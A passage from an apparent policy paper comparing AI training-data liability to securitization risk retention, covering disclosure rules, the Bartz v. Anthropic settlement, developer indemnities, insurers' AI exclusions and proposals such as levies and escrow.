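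Strauss and colleagues model their proposal on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. Under that rule, a listed company must report a serious cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of judging it "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. It must also describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risks. Strauss and colleagues want an equivalent item for AI incidents and a standing AI section in the annual report, with labels that software can read. For training data, a company would consider reporting a material change in where its data comes from, such as the addition of sensitive datasets, and would disclose each year which outside data sources it depends on.

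They argue that current reports contain little of this. Their sample has 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A small language model classified the tone of the filings it could read, and about two-thirds were positive. Companies mostly reported deals and financial results. Some of that tilt is expected because the form specifically asks for major agreements and earnings, but it supports the claim that risks rarely appear.

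Company-level reports to investors would have skilled readers, an experienced regulator and legal liability for false statements. Their weakness is the test of materiality. Investors would want to know about a $1.5 billion copyright settlement like Anthropic's, but a single novel would not matter to them, just as car lenders told the SEC that a single loan was immaterial. Shareholders may also gain from unlicensed data as long as nobody sues. The reports could therefore warn investors about a developer's legal risks without helping an author learn whether her book was used.

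Companies can also avoid the plan's requirements by staying private. Regulation D lets them raise unlimited sums from wealthy or professional investors without taking on the reporting duties of a listed company. Like Rule 144A, it is based on the idea that such buyers can look after themselves. A 2012 law raised the number of shareholders that triggers reporting from 500 to 2,000, and a fund that pools many investors counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind the fund and require registration once a company had raised, for example, $1 billion in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Strauss and colleagues wrote. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it now has to file these reports, while developers that stay private do not.

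## Whether AI developers could be made to keep a share of the risk

Before 2008, a mortgage lender could sell a bad loan and leave the buyer with the loss. An AI developer usually keeps its model and sells access to it, so an author whose book the developer copied knows which company to sue. Developers therefore already carry most of the legal risk of their own copying, whereas the sponsor of an American securitization has to keep only 5 percent of the credit risk on its loans. But developers lose money only if somebody discovers a problem with the data, proves it and can put a price on it. How likely that is depends on the problem.

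| What is wrong with the data | Who suffers first | What can move the loss to the developer | Why much of it does not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer copied it unlawfully | The rightsholder | Copyright suits, and promises to cover customers' legal costs | The owner may not know, or may not have registered the work |
| It contains private information | The people it describes | Fines and privacy suits | They rarely learn that they are in the data |
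| It is inaccurate or unrepresentative | The business customer and the people it makes decisions about | Very little | Developers sell a model's answers without a warranty |

A developer can also shift losses to a data supplier by requiring it to promise that its material is lawful. Such a promise is worth only what the supplier can pay, as buyers of New Century's loans discovered. Using a separate data collector offers less protection, because a developer that takes over a pirated collection makes its own copy.

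### The Bartz settlement

The largest loss a developer has suffered over training data so far came from pirated books. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but left the piracy claims for trial.

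Anthropic settled a copyright class action for $1.5 billion. It said it had faced "inordinate pressure" to avoid a trial that could have cost more than $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. A second judge approved the terms on 20 July 2026, and they appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The fund covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each, and owners had claimed 91.3 percent of them by April 2026. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website in late November, the first payments were expected that week, at about 70 percent of each award.

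The settlement is weaker evidence about training than its size suggests. Anthropic paid for how it had acquired the books, and said it had not used the pirated files to train any commercially released model. Copyright owners gave up their claims over past copying but kept any claims over what the models produce and Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025.

#### How the court got a list of books

The settlement depended on a list of the affected works. Neither the EU's template nor California's law requires such a list. Library Genesis, one of the pirate sites, published a catalogue with one row per book, giving its title, author, publisher, year, ISBN (the standard book number) and checksum. An Anthropic co-founder had downloaded this catalogue along with the books. Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let the owners sue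 as a group on condition that their lawyers filed a similar table. Alsup also ordered Anthropic to hand over the titles, authors, publishers and ISBNs of its downloads, according to Mondaq's *Judge Certifies Authors' Copyright Class Action Against Anthropic*.

Alsup refused to certify a group for Books3, another pirated collection, partly because its files came with too little information to identify the titles easily. The pirates behind the other collections had kept good records, similar to a loan file for each book, which made Anthropic easier to sue. A developer with poor records might escape a group claim, so liability alone could encourage developers to keep fewer records. A duty to keep them would reduce that incentive, as would a presumption against a developer that cannot say what it trained on, like the one in the TRAIN Act.

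Many owners got nothing because the settlement list includes only books that have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and were registered with the Copyright Office in time. Early estimates of eligible works ran as high as seven million, but most did not meet the requirements, according to Publishers Weekly's *Opening Shots* (2025). Owners of unlisted books can still sue, though usually one at a time. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement, whom the court declined to hear.

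#### Whether the price deters piracy

For a registered book, $3,000 is a strong deterrent. If a developer could buy a copy for $20 and scan it cheaply, piracy would save it money only when the chance of having to pay the $3,000 was below 1 in 150. For an unregistered book, American law generally offers no fixed damages, so the owner must prove her loss, which a court might set near the $20 price. Piracy is then cheaper than buying unless the developer is almost certain to have to pay.

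Owners also depend on the developer staying solvent. According to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), filed by the owners' lawyers, Anthropic was to pay $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval, and then two payments of $450 million each, due on set dates or earlier if Anthropic raised enough new money. A struggling start-up might have paid the first instalment and then failed.

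### Promises to customers

Developers also choose to take on some of their customers' legal risk by offering indemnities, which are promises to pay if a third party sues the customer. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Microsoft, Adobe, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies offering indemnities by the end of 2023, but users of free versions generally get no protection.

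Google Cloud makes separate promises to cover claims that Google infringed somebody's rights by training on their material and claims about what the model generates. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make both promises to paying customers. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 covers claims that the service itself infringes, and its *Service terms* (2026) add claims about outputs for business customers who use its API or its Enterprise, education and health care products.

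Each company limits the promise about outputs:

| Developer | Cases it does not cover |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outputs the customer changed or combined with other technology, the customer's own inputs, and uses the customer should have known were infringing |
| OpenAI | Much the same, plus customers who switched off or ignored its filters or citations, and all test versions of products |
| Google | Outputs the customer kept using after a rightsholder complained, and models the customer adapted with data it had no right to use |

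All three also exclude trademark claims over outputs that customers use in trade. Google's clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, applies only to paid services. The exclusion for combinations could matter most in practice, because nearly every business product combines a model with other software. Anthropic applies this exclusion only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination, which leaves room for dispute. OpenAI's exclusion for combined outputs has no such limit.

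These promises resemble an originator's promise to buy back bad loans, but they cover only intellectual property claims. For most other losses, Anthropic and OpenAI limit what they owe to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose a firm pays $60,000 a year for the model behind its hiring tool. If a software company wins $2 million from the firm over code the model copied, the developer pays all of it unless an exclusion applies. If rejected applicants win the same amount because the model treated them unfairly, the developer would normally owe at most $60,000. It might owe nothing, since the contract makes the customer responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit its purpose.

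The contracts also shift some losses to customers, who must compensate the developer for claims that arise from material they supplied or from prohibited uses.

### What insurers will not cover

The firm with the hiring tool may not be able to rely on its insurer to pay instead, because American insurers are withdrawing from this risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced an exclusion for commercial general liability policies, the basic cover businesses buy against claims by outsiders. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Advertising injury normally includes copyright claims over a firm's advertisements.

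The exclusion is optional for insurers, and many are adding it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers applying to state regulators to use ISO's three AI forms. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force in August, with no state-approved product to replace the lost cover.

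Some insurers go further and write "absolute" AI exclusions. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) describes one from Berkley, though it notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* warns that absolute exclusions can remove all cover once AI use or development is involved. Britain seems to be taking a different path. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers there now state expressly that they cover AI.

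An AI exclusion in an insurance policy leaves the loss with the policyholder. A developer without insurance keeps its own risk, much as a securitization sponsor with a retained stake does. A business customer can be left with the loss if the developer offers no warranty and the customer's insurer excludes AI.

### Comparing the parts of the retention rule

Risk retention works because regulators can define the loss, fix the sponsor's share, stop the sponsor from passing it on and exempt loans they consider safe. Regulators would find each of these harder to do for training data.

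#### A loss in dollars

A missed mortgage payment has a definite dollar amount. For copyright infringement, the rough equivalent is statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the owner's loss. These normally run from $750 to $150,000 per work, so the total for the books on the Bartz list could have been anything from $362 million to $72 billion. A regulator could not sensibly require a developer to hold 5 percent of a figure that could vary by a factor of 200. Private or unrepresentative data has no comparable schedule of damages.

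Some proposals would make it easier for victims to recover these losses through strict liability, which does not require them to prove carelessness. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, backed by compulsory insurance. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed something similar for developers in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), though he was concerned with large-scale disasters.

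Strict liability would change little for pirated books, because American copyright law already holds a copier liable whether or not it knew it was infringing. It could matter more for privacy and unfair decisions, but a rejected job applicant would still have to show that the training data caused the rejection, rather than the employer's criteria or the customer's instructions. In 2022 the European Commission rejected the Parliament's approach and proposed helping victims prove the cause instead. It dropped the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers.

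Opponents of strict liability also argue that it would make developers pay for harm their customers caused and would favour large companies that can afford lawsuits. The first objection is strongest for general-purpose models, whose developers do not know every use, and weaker for harm that results from the choice of training data, which the developer controls.

#### A fixed share

Since nobody can measure the loss in advance, proposals for AI usually call for a share of revenue or a levy. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on copyrighted works in return for royalties set as a percentage of revenue. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, dissented and asked for a text and data mining exception instead. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben suggested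 a levy on AI systems that would go to funds supporting human authors. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that the government should let the market for voluntary licences develop without intervening.

A levy could compensate authors whom lawsuits miss, including those who never registered their work, but it doesn't reward developers for being careful. If two developers each earn $1 billion, a 2 percent levy costs each of them $20 million, even if one licensed all its training data and the other used pirated books and owes the copyright holders $15 million.

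An escrow would be closer to retention. Each developer would deposit the same $20 million with a third party, which would pay valid claims from it and return the rest after, say, five years. The careful developer would get back $20 million, and the other would get back $5 million. The deposit would work like a first-loss stake, and owners could collect even if the developer went bankrupt.

A developer would lose its escrow deposit only if owners discovered the copying, so the $15 million at stake would give it a reason to hide what it had used. Mortgage retention largely avoids this problem because a sponsor loses money when borrowers stop paying, even if no investor finds out why. To be effective, an escrow would need work-level disclosure or an auditor.

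#### A ban on hedging

A sponsor may not insure its retained stake against losses on its own loans. Proposals for compulsory insurance, by contrast, would require developers to pass some of the risk on, because their purpose is to make sure that victims get paid.

The two aims can be combined. An insurer that expects to pay claims over pirated data has a reason to inspect the data before setting a price, as B-piece buyers inspect commercial mortgages. If the law also made the developer pay the first part of every claim from its own funds, the developer would keep a share of the risk. But American insurers' current reluctance is a serious obstacle. If no insurer would write the policy, requiring one would amount to a ban on releasing models.

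#### An exemption for licensed data

Matulionyte proposes protecting developers from damages if they make reasonable efforts at transparency. A narrower safe harbor would protect only developers that train on licensed data. Such exemptions can become too broad. When regulators exempted safe mortgages from the risk retention rule, they made the exemption as broad as the law allowed.

Whether licensed data needs an exemption depends on the type of rule. Under ordinary liability, a developer with valid licences has little to pay. But a levy or escrow ties up money even when all the data is licensed, just as a retained stake in a securitization does even when every borrower repays.

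If one unlicensed text disqualified a whole model, the exemption would at first cover few models trained on the open web. A sponsor can fix a similar mistake by buying back the loan within 90 days, but a developer might have to retrain its model. Developers would then press lawmakers to relax the test, perhaps by treating web pages as safe if their owners had not opted out. That would cover most of the web and make the exemption as wide as the one for mortgages. Lawmakers might well agree, because universities and small companies cannot afford many licences.

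Courts may create a wide exemption without new legislation. If higher courts agree with Alsup that training is fair use, a developer that buys its books lawfully will owe their authors nothing for training on them, even without a licence. A retention rule tied to legal liability would then leave developers with little risk.

A license settles only the copyright question. A fully licensed archive can still contain medical details about living people or represent some groups badly. A safe harbor should therefore protect developers only against copyright claims. It should also apply work by work, so if a developer makes a mistake about one work, it keeps its protection for the others. Because this protection gives developers a reason to label unlicensed works as licensed, they should have to show a license from somebody who held the rights.
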